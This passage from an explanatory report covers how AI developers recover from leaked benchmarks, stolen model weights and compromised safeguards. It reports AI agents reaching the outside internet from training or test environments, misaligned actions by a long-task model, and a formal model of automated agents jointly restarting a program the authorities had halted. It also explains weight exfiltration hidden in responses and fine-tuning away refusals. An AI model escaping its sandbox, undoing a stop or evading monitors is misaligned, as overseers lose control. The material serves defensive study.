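3. If the difference is smaller, it reports the practice score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it reports the holdout score with a little noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

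Suppose T is 4 points. A model that scores 72% on the practice set and 70% on the holdout will probably receive its practice score, 72%. A model that scores 85% and 71% has overfitted to the practice questions and will receive a score near 71%. The noise makes it hard to infer the answer to any single question from a small change in the score.

Let m be the number of submissions, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance that any reported score exceeds that error. Dwork and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds until B submissions have overfitted the practice set, as long as the number of holdout questions is at least

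C · (ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

where C is a constant. A submission counts as overfitted here if its practice score differs from its true average by more than τ/2. Submissions that do not overfit cost very little, because m appears only inside logarithms.

The guarantee still requires a large test. If C is 1, the formula gives about 29,000 questions for 1,000 submissions, an error of at most 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of 10. Allowing a million submissions raises this only to about 51,000. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, although the algorithm may work better in practice than the bound suggests.

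Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data in which 10,000 attributes had no connection with the label to be predicted, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. When an analyst repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to choose attributes, the resulting classifier appeared to be about 63% accurate on it. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was about 50%.

The method does not help once the questions themselves leak. A model that has memorised the holdout will get a high score on it, and the algorithm will report that score. Once the budget is exhausted, the only remedy is a new holdout.

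### Retiring questions, as exam boards do

Exam boards face a similar problem when candidates take a computerised test on different days, because early candidates can tell later ones the questions. In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent employees to take the computerised Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and they memorised many of the questions. The test's owner temporarily suspended computerised testing.

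Suppose an exam draws 30 questions at random from a pool of 600, and each of 50 candidates remembers ten and posts them online. Together they will reveal about 57% of the pool. Many computerised exams are more vulnerable because they choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, and so use the most informative questions far more often than the rest.

Sympson and Hetter (1985) devised a widely used way to limit how often each question appears. The exam board runs simulations to estimate how often the software would select each question. If it would select one for 60% of candidates and the limit is 20%, the software presents that question only one in three times that it selects it, and otherwise moves on to the next best question. The board repeats the simulations because holding back one question makes the software select others more often. With 30 questions per exam and a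 limit of 20%, the pool needs at least 150 questions.

The board also retires questions. If 10,000 people a year take the exam, they see 300,000 questions in total. A board that retires each question after 500 viewings has to write 600 new ones a year, enough to replace the whole pool. If it allows 2,000 viewings, it needs only 150 new questions, but four times as many people will have seen each question before the board retires it. A board can also retire a question early if candidates suddenly start getting it right more often without improving on the others.

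The owner of an AI evaluation could do the same, but would use up the questions faster, because a developer's server can record every question while a human candidate may remember ten. If the owner draws 500 questions at random from a pool of 5,000 for each run, a developer who keeps its logs will have seen 88% of the pool after 20 runs. The owner therefore has to count runs per developer, and retire a question for everyone if it appears in public.

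Giving each model different questions also makes comparisons less precise. If two equally good models each solve half of their own 500 questions on average, their scores will often differ by several points by chance, and by more than 6 points about one time in 20. Exam boards reduce this error by estimating each question's difficulty from earlier results and adjusting the scores. For AI models, contamination can distort those estimates, because a question that many models have memorised looks easy.

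### What a new test does not restore

A new set of questions can measure later models without letting them use answers memorised from the old set, but they can still use other things they learned from it. A model trained on thousands of old questions may have learned how such questions are worded and what the grader accepts. It will then do better on new questions in the same format than on the real work the test is supposed to represent. Comparing scores on old and new questions will not reveal this, because the model has the same advantage on both, so the owner also needs a test in a different format.

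Scores from the old and new sets are not comparable. If a model gets 80% on the old set and 60% on the new one, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have memorised some of the old ones. An older model can help separate these explanations if its training data predates both the old questions and their source material. If that model also does worse on the new set, the new questions are probably harder. This check is only possible if someone has kept a working copy of the older model.

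Even scores on the same questions may not be comparable if the software used to run the test changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores improved significantly. It retested the key models and now leaves the earlier results out of its standard chart.

People may also keep using the old set. OpenAI could stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but could only ask other companies to stop. The verifiers here are everyone who reads a score and decides whether to believe it. Epoch AI has labelled the benchmark "Flawed", which is a kind of revocation notice, but readers who see a score in an advertisement will not see the label.

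Past decisions based on a leaked evaluation set also need review, just as the owner of a stolen signing key has to work out which signatures are in doubt. A model's training data cutoff works much like a trusted timestamp. If the cutoff is earlier than the leak, the model cannot have memorised the answers in training, and its result may stand. SWE-bench Verified has no clear leak date to compare, because its bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

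A company should probably begin with the models that narrowly passed a test on which a high score meant safety, such as one that scored 95.1% for refusing harmful requests. It can retest that model with new requests and add a stricter classifier if the model refuses only 93% of them. It can add the classifier only while the model runs on its own servers. If it released the weights for download because of the old score, people who have copies can ignore the new result.

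## Leaked model weights

Rotation cannot restore protection after someone steals a model's weights, because the thief can run them without a verifier and a new model does not weaken the stolen copy. The new model may also share weaknesses with the old one, as a retrained classifier can with its predecessor, and the thief could find them by studying the stolen weights.

The thief needs hardware to run the model. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) takes up 3.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fill the memory of 45 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a company or government could buy it, and smaller models need far less.

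### What a leak takes away

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, study open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. A thief's copy is in much the same position. It leaves behind most of the safeguards that surround a hosted model, meaning one that a company runs on its own servers:

- Refusals are part of the weights, because the company trained the model to decline certain requests. But the thief can remove them by training the model further. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards.
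- Classifiers are separate programs, and the thief can leave them out.
- Logging stops, so the company cannot see what people ask the model or learn from new attacks on it.
- Account bans have no effect, because the thief does not need an account.
- Corrections do not reach the copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

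A leak can also weaken the safeguards on the hosted version. As with a stolen classifier, the thief can search for jailbreaks in private and then try the successful ones on the company's servers.

### Meta's LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests, including one to the code-sharing website GitHub for a program that downloaded the weights.

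A takedown request can make a file harder for casual users to find by removing a web page, but it cannot delete copies people already have, and BitTorrent has no central server to shut down. Within days of the leak, programmers were running the smallest model on a laptop. That July, Meta released its next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos

Outsiders can also access a model without getting its weights, and this kind of breach is much easier to repair. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release, and gave about 40 companies access to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

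According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The location was therefore a poor secret, because people who knew those practices could predict it.

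The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's systems. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access, so it is unclear when or how the group's use ended. But Anthropic controlled the servers, and could cancel the contractor's credentials, move the model or shut it down, leaving the group with only the answers it had already received. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

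Two months later, a US export order showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from some users while others keep it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other versions of Mythos shut down, but some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. If all three had held the weights, nobody could have taken the model away from ENISA alone without its cooperation.

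### Copying a model through its answers

Closing accounts is less effective against someone whose goal is to collect the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Watermark forgers also use this technique, called distillation, but on a much smaller scale.

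The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match, so to notice the copying, a company has to recognise that many accounts are working together. It can then close them to stop the collection, but it cannot take back the answers or make another company delete a model trained on them. The copier can also leave refusals out of the training data, and the new model will not have Claude's classifiers.

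*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on another model's answers typically perform significantly worse than the model they imitate. Stopping the collection of answers early therefore limits the harm, whereas someone with the complete weights has the whole model.

### Catching a theft before it is complete

Weights are large, so copying them out of a data centre over a network takes time. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. If so, a company that notices the theft halfway through can still prevent most of the loss.

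They consider a hacker who has taken over a server that runs the model but cannot enter the building. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the hacker has to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses to accounts that the hacker controls. The theft then takes this many days:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the hacker controls, and s is the fraction of each response that can carry hidden data.

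The table applies their estimates to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. It uses the highest values they consider for the number of hacker accounts (200,000) and for the hidden share of each response (10%).

| What each user receives per day | Time to steal the weights uncompressed | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
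| The text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the hacker has a 0.25% chance of completing the 6,000-day theft and an 83% chance of completing the 188-day one.

Compression damages the model, so the thief has to repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 1.15 lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 56.5% to 54.9% after repair. At 0.58 bits, which is closer to 32-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters lost 9.3 percentage points at 2.26 bits, though it had much less repair training. Brown and colleagues expect large models to compress better, based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, but they did not test how well a compressed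 large model performs. The right-hand column is therefore a pessimistic estimate, and the thief might end up with a noticeably worse model.

An upload limit caps how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Brown and colleagues call such limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, and credit the idea to Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The limit has to leave room for the output customers need, so it works best if the servers with the weights send out only text. If other machines turn that text into images and speech, the company can still limit a theft to what the first row of the table shows.

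### Checking whether the model wrote its own responses

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to limit how much data a thief can hide in text. A model picks its tokens at random, but the software derives the randomness from a number called a seed. If someone runs the same model on the same prompt with the same seed, it should pick almost exactly the same tokens. A hacked server that hides data in a response has to change some of them. The proposed system, called inference verification, works as follows:

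1. A gateway outside the model server records every prompt and response, along with the seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks some of these records at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each position in the response, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick the token that appears there.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would be very unlikely to pick, and the security team investigates significant discrepancies.

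The check is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing the response, because the complete response already exists and the model can process all its tokens in one pass instead of generating them one after another.

Two untampered runs can differ slightly, because processors round numbers differently depending on how many requests they handle at once. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choice between these plausible tokens. A choice between two tokens carries one bit, so if 2% of positions offer such a choice, the thief can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits if the thief could choose freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

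The measured limit was less strict, partly because some honest tokens look suspicious and the system has to allow them. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the capacity otherwise available, while the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 honest tokens. This slows a theft at least 200-fold, which they estimate would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

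Compression would cancel much of this gain. A thief who could shrink the model 16-fold would need about 12.5 days instead of 200. But without verification the same thief would need an hour and a half, so verification would still give the company much more time to respond.

The calculated limit applies however the thief hides the data, which makes it stronger evidence than a test against a few known methods. It holds only if the thief cannot control the records or the checking server, or predict which responses the server will check. The method also does not prevent theft by routes that avoid the model's responses, such as a member of staff walking out with a backup.

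When a theft takes 200 days, the ordinary release of new models can work a little like rotation. If the company retires a model after 150 days and removes it from its servers, the thief is left with three-quarters of it. Pieces of a successor trained from scratch would not supply the missing quarter. But if the company made the successor by training the old model slightly further, most of the weights would have barely changed, and the thief might be able to combine pieces of the two models.

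### Rotating the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested a way to change a model's weights every day without changing what the model does, which Shlegeris had proposed in 2023. It uses the part of the model that calculates attention, the weight each token gives to earlier ones. This part contains a query matrix, W_Q, and a key matrix, W_K, which are tables of numbers and have nothing to do with cryptographic keys. If the lists of numbers x and y represent two tokens, the attention score between them is

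xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns. The score depends on the two matrices only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. The company can therefore pick any matrix O that has an inverse, and make these replacements:

W_Q′ = (O⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q

W_K′ = O W_K

The product stays the same, because O⁻¹ and O cancel out:

W_Q′ᵀ W_K′ = W_Qᵀ O⁻¹ O W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

This is like replacing 6 × 4 with 12 × 2. Both equal 24, but someone who steals the 6 on Monday and the 2 on Tuesday gets 6 × 2 = 12. If the company picks a new O every day and a thief takes the weights in small pieces, pieces from different days won't work together.

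A thief can undo the change because the layer still performs the same function, which the thief can use as a fixed reference. Brown and colleagues confirmed this for a single layer of a small model. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder, so the method might still cause a thief some extra work.

A similar method works much better for cryptographic keys. Suppose two servers hold random-looking numbers a and b that add up to a secret key. Each night they agree on a random number r and change their shares to a + r and b − r. A thief who copies the first share on Monday and the second on Tuesday gets a total that is off by r and reveals nothing about the key. Each share can be completely random because it has no function until someone combines the two. A model server uses its weights all day, so they have to contain a working model however the company disguises them.

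### Tracing a leaked copy

A company may be able to trace a leaked copy to its source. Brown and colleagues describe a forensic watermark, a pattern of small changes to the weights themselves rather than to the text the model writes. The pattern holds a 128-bit message, which can record the data centre or server and the exact time, so each server could have slightly different weights. Adding the watermark takes about a tenth of a second on one processor once the weights are loaded.

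After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The watermark can therefore survive fine-tuning by a thief who does not know about it. However, the team marked only one layer and did not test whether someone could remove the watermark deliberately. A thief who compresses the weights heavily to steal them might also damage it, since compression discards fine detail.

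If the watermark survives, the company learns which server the weights leaked from and roughly when. It can then repair that server, replace the credentials stored there and look for other losses from the same period. It can also use the watermark as evidence in court. But the company must first obtain the leaked weights, which it may never do if a government runs the stolen model in secret. Identifying the source also does not stop the stolen copy from working.

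### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker who has leaked weights can remove the model's refusals, so a company might try to ensure that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. A program searched each document for terms from a list. In the strictest version, it discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put some back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

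The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. They measured knowledge with questions on subjects that are related to biological weapons but not very dangerous themselves. On questions that models could not answer just by comparing the options, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

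The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. By comparison, several hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated it, but the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

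O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The question set and papers they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

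Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. An attacker who already has the right passage may need little help from the model, though the model could still explain the passage to a novice.

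Filtering seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training data. Other researchers found that it did not reliably prevent toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, neither of which requires special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering may be difficult for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. The *Deep Ignorance* results are encouraging, but they come from small models and multiple-choice questions, so they do not establish how well filtering would protect a frontier model.

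A company has to filter the data before it trains the model, so filtering can't help after an unfiltered model has leaked. But filtering does let the company keep part of the model's usefulness in a form it can withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a hosted model without the dangerous material and put that material in a database for trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the database, and the provider could end a user's access to the database at any time.

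### Encrypted weights and weights tied to hardware

Encryption can make the theft of model weights recoverable if the thief gets only the encrypted file. If someone copies an encrypted backup, the company can encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. The stolen file is then useless unless the thief already has the old key or breaks the encryption. Encryption restores a kind of verifier, because running the model requires a key that the company can withhold.

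Encrypted storage protects the weights only until a server decrypts them to run the model. The hackers in Brown and colleagues' calculations have already reached the decrypted weights, so it would not stop them. Confidential computing can reduce this exposure by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the processor. Brown and colleagues also mention that some Nvidia processors run only authorised software, though not every server uses this feature. These measures make the decrypted weights harder to reach. If someone extracts them anyway, the company can stop sending keys to that machine, but this will not disable the extracted copy, which is already decrypted.

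A company could also encrypt each copy of the model with a key that exists only inside one chip, so that a copied file would not run on any other chip. This is most useful while the chip stays in a guarded data centre. If the company sells a phone or robot with the model inside, the buyer can attack the chip at home, as buyers did with Blu-ray players. The designers of Blu-ray's copy protection could encrypt later films with new keys, but new keys would not protect a model that a buyer had already extracted in full.

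### Helping people defend themselves

A company that cannot take back a leaked model can still help the people the model endangers. The company has the same model, and often a better one, which defenders can use to find their weaknesses before an attacker does.

Anthropic gave companies that make widely used software early access to Mythos before any leak of its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. If someone later stole the weights, they could not use those flaws against anyone who had installed the patches.

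Early access is risky because every organisation that receives it adds people who might let others in. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the 40 companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The risk is easier to accept when the model is hosted. If Anthropic had sent the weights to all 40 companies, a single careless employee could have caused a permanent leak.

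Defenders also need time. Some computer makers took most of a year to release the firmware updates for Intel's processor flaws, and a patch protects only the people who install it. Lindner expects smaller companies to have more trouble keeping up. Software updates can't protect people from a pathogen, so if a leaked model could help someone make one, defenders would need vaccines, treatments and disease monitoring, which generally take much longer to prepare than a patch.

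### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model becomes less of an advantage as public models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, a stolen leading model will stay ahead of open-weight models for about that long.

This is another reason to slow a theft down. If inference verification stretches a theft to 200 days, the thief might finish with as much as five and a half months of that advantage left, or with none. Rinberg and colleagues therefore hold that a model leaked over months or years may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it.

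A thief's advantage over everyone else shrinks as the stolen model ages, but the model remains as capable as before. If it can help a novice make a weapon, it can still do so a year later. Once public models can do the same, the leak matters less, but only because the danger has become more widespread.

The thief can also do a lot of harm before defenders catch up. A hacker with a model that is good at finding software flaws would gain most by using it immediately, before many people have patched those flaws. Documents stolen in the first weeks stay exposed even after a better model appears.

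Public models might also take much longer to catch up with the stolen model in one dangerous subject than in general. If the developers of open-weight models filter biology from their training data and the stolen model's developer did not, the stolen model could remain the better source of that knowledge for years, even after newer models surpass it at everything else. The thief can also keep training the stolen model or use it to help build a better one. A rival company that started a year behind could close most of the gap this way, and it would keep that progress long after the stolen weights became obsolete.

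## Designing and testing a safeguard for replacement

A company can do little once its model's weights have leaked. But for most other safeguards, recovery depends on what the company prepared beforehand, and researchers have paid little attention to this preparation. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) collected 452 safeguards from 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and classed 247 as prevention, 141 as detection, 48 as containment, 14 as correction and only 2 as recovery.

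The last figure, two, depends on a narrow definition of recovery. The review classifies cleaning up a poisoned memory or rolling back a bad software component as correction, and reserves "recovery" for measures such as revocation, audit trails and notifying people downstream. If recovery means restoring the protection by any means, it includes both groups, which make up 16 of the 452 safeguards, or 3.5%. The classification was also uncertain. Before settling their differences, two coders agreed on the type of only 69% of the 165 safeguards they could compare. Classifying a few safeguards differently could have doubled or tripled the figure of two, but the overall picture would hardly have changed, since 86% of the safeguards aim to prevent or detect attacks. The count covers published work up to July 2026, and companies may do more in practice.

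*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined ten benchmarks for the security of AI agents. None measured how long a system takes to recover or how soon a revoked permission stops working. The paper recommends that developers specify at deployment how a system will recover, instead of improvising after an incident.

### Preparing the replacements

Suppose an invented company, Tarnbrook, sells laboratory chemicals. Its AI assistant answers customers' questions and places their orders, and a classifier blocks answers that would help someone make a dangerous substance. Tarnbrook begins by listing everything an attacker might steal or learn, and what depends on it:

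| Part | What depends on it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Order key | The assistant's access to orders and delivery addresses | A spare key, in minutes |
| Classifier | Blocking dangerous answers | A reserve classifier, in hours |
| Private test questions | Deciding whether a classifier is good enough to use | Unused questions, in hours (new ones take six weeks to write) |
| Signing key | Customers' ability to check that a safety data sheet is genuine | A new key and certificate, in a day |

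The list should also record where each part is stored. Tarnbrook discovers that the first three are on the same server, so one break-in would expose them all. Such a list can easily leave something out. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and the monitoring meant to catch that kind of traffic did not cover the agent's training environment.

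Next, Tarnbrook checks which protections depend on a secret rule. The assistant asks for a licence when an order exceeds an unpublished amount, so anyone who learns the amount can order slightly less. Tarnbrook replaces this rule by giving each licensed customer a random code, which the ordering program requires for any restricted chemical. Tarnbrook can publish the new rule and cancel a code if someone steals it. It cannot make the same change to the classifier, because the classifier's protection depends on its judgement.

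Tarnbrook then limits the access each secret gives. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent running under a person's account inherits more access than any single task requires. Tarnbrook's order key originally gave access to the records of all 60,000 customers. Tarnbrook limits it to the 400 or so orders awaiting delivery, which reduces the number of addresses a thief could take by more than 99%. The disadvantage is that using narrower keys leaves Tarnbrook with more of them to track and replace.

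The replacements have to exist before anyone needs them. Tarnbrook writes 1,000 test questions and seals away a random half of them unused. It builds the reserve classifier on a different model and with different training data, so that it is less likely to share the original's weaknesses. It keeps all the reserves, including the spare key, away from the server that holds the originals.

One set of reserves may not be enough. If Tarnbrook suffers one compromise a year on average, at random times, each compromise has an 11% chance of being followed by another within the six weeks it takes to write new questions. The real chance is probably higher, because an intruder who got in once may still have a way in.

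### Stopping, and staying stopped

While it installs a replacement, a company can keep the system running, stop part of it, or stop everything, and it helps to decide which beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had new tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if they could not resolve the alert in that time. When the agent reached the outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within 15 minutes. But the training run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff were confused about whether to pause it. Someone shut it down by hand after two and a half hours.

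OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Outsiders cannot check whether such a condition has been met, and staff eager to resume could interpret it generously.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is useful, but it would have saved little time in September, because the main delay seems to have come before anyone gave the order.

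A threshold set in advance can reduce such hesitation. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its AI development for two weeks. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing if a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had decided that an unreleased model called Astra did.

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all such evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* says that the halt to internal evaluations was brief.

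Anthropic also built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The evaluations could continue, but they could no longer measure how a model behaves on the live web.

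Anthropic also set conditions for some of its product teams, which it had moved to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

A stop does not last if someone else can restart the system. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines this problem in a model of a computing system run by five automated agents. The model was worked through by hand, not simulated. It begins just after the authorities stop a high-risk program. One agent can label a program as critical and prepare a standby copy of it. Another can start the standby copy of any critical program. Neither can undo the stop alone, but together they can, because the stop covers only the copies that existed when the authorities gave the order. Of the 31 possible groups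 of agents, 10 could restart the program.

Sahoo and Shenk then gave the authorities independent monitoring and a login that the agents could not cancel. The authorities could now see the program running and stop it again, but the agents could still restart it. The stop lasted if no agent could override it, or if the authorities took away the power to restart. To prevent any restart, they had to remove that power before or when they stopped the program, since an agent could otherwise restart it in between. Removing that power has a drawback, because the same agent also restarts legitimate programs.

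The model shows what a set of permissions allows but doesn't estimate how often agents would use them this way. Automatic restoration, one part of the model, is common in practice. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, keeps restoring the programs specified in its settings. An engineer who stops a program without changing the settings may see it start again moments later.

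Tarnbrook decides that if the order key is in doubt, ordering will stop, and if the classifier is in doubt, staff will answer all chemistry questions. The engineer on duty can impose either restriction without asking a manager. Tarnbrook's deployment program automatically restarts the assistant after a crash, so the engineer has to disable automatic restarts first.

### Rehearsing the replacement

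Tarnbrook practises every month on a copy of its system. It times separately how long staff take to notice the problem, decide what to do, install the replacement, and confirm that every verifier refuses the old part. A single total would hide a delay like OpenAI's in September, when the company detected the problem quickly but was slow to decide what to do.

A year of successful rehearsals is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the procedure failed 22% of the time, Tarnbrook would have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing 12 successes in a row. Rehearsals are most useful for finding faults, such as an expired spare key.

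Past failures are useful for testing new safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. Replaying past failures cannot test how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

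### A compromise, hour by hour

Tarnbrook has taken one more precaution. Beside the real order key it keeps a decoy, which opens nothing and which no legitimate program uses. If anyone tries the decoy, an alarm goes off. One Tuesday, an intruder breaks into the server:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The intruder copies the order key, the decoy, the classifier and the 500 test questions in use. |
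| 09:40 | The intruder uses the order key to read the delivery addresses on 400 open orders. |
| 13:00 | The intruder tries the decoy, and the alarm reaches the engineer on duty. |
| 13:10 | The engineer disables automatic restarts, halts ordering and sends chemistry questions to staff. The stolen key no longer works. |
| 13:25 | The engineer disconnects the server that the intruder broke into. |
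| 13:45 | The engineer installs the spare key on a clean server, revokes the old one, and checks that the ordering program refuses it. |
| 14:30 | Staff start testing the reserve classifier on the 500 sealed questions. |
| 16:00 | The reserve classifier passes, and the assistant answers chemistry questions again. |
| 17:30 | Staff finish checking the day's orders for fakes, and ordering resumes. |

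The stolen key worked for four hours and ten minutes, and nobody knew about the theft for the first four hours. If the engineer had responded twice as fast, the intruder would have lost access only five minutes sooner. Tarnbrook would gain much more from an earlier alarm, such as one that goes off when a program reads hundreds of addresses in a few minutes.

The reserve classifier blocks 240 of the 250 harmful requests in the sealed set, so its true blocking rate on requests like these is probably between 93% and 98%. It also refuses 8 of the 250 harmless ones, where the old classifier would typically refuse 3. Tarnbrook accepts the extra refusals for a few weeks while it trains a better classifier. Tarnbrook also starts writing a new reserve, because the sealed questions are now in use.

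The intruder keeps the 400 addresses, the old questions and a copy of the old classifier. By practising on that copy, the intruder may find prompts that also get past the reserve, though fewer than if Tarnbrook had retrained the same design. The signing key was in a separate device, so customers can still trust the safety data sheets.

Without its preparations, Tarnbrook might have learned of the theft only when customers complained about fraud, and the thief could have taken all 60,000 records. Tarnbrook would also have had no second classifier, so it would have had to close the chemistry service for weeks or keep using a classifier that an attacker could study for as long as they liked.

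### Whether to keep the design secret

Tarnbrook also has to decide how much to tell outsiders about its safeguards. Hall and colleagues argue against relying on secrecy, because a malicious person may find a flaw even if no one publishes it. Publishing the flaw pressures the designers to fix it and helps others avoid repeating it. Computer security researchers usually tell the developer privately, then publish after allowing time for repairs.

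This advice rested mainly on experience until Park and Park (2026) analysed part of it as a game in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In the simplest version, two hackers each choose between two systems that differ only in whether their design is open or closed. Examining the open system is free, while examining the closed one costs k. A malicious hacker who finds a flaw first gains V_B by exploiting or selling it, and an honest one gains V_G by reporting it. Park and Park assume that V_B is larger than V_G, because criminals can earn far more from a flaw than honest researchers can. If both hackers choose the same system, the more skilled one is more likely to win.

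Suppose the hackers are equally skilled, k is 2, V_B is 10 and V_G is 3. A hacker who expects the other to examine the open system has a 50% chance of winning there, but is certain to win by examining the closed one. A malicious hacker expects a gain of 5 from the open system and 10 − 2 = 8 from the closed one. An honest hacker expects 1.5 from the open system and 3 − 2 = 1 from the closed one. The closed design therefore deters the honest hacker but not the malicious one.

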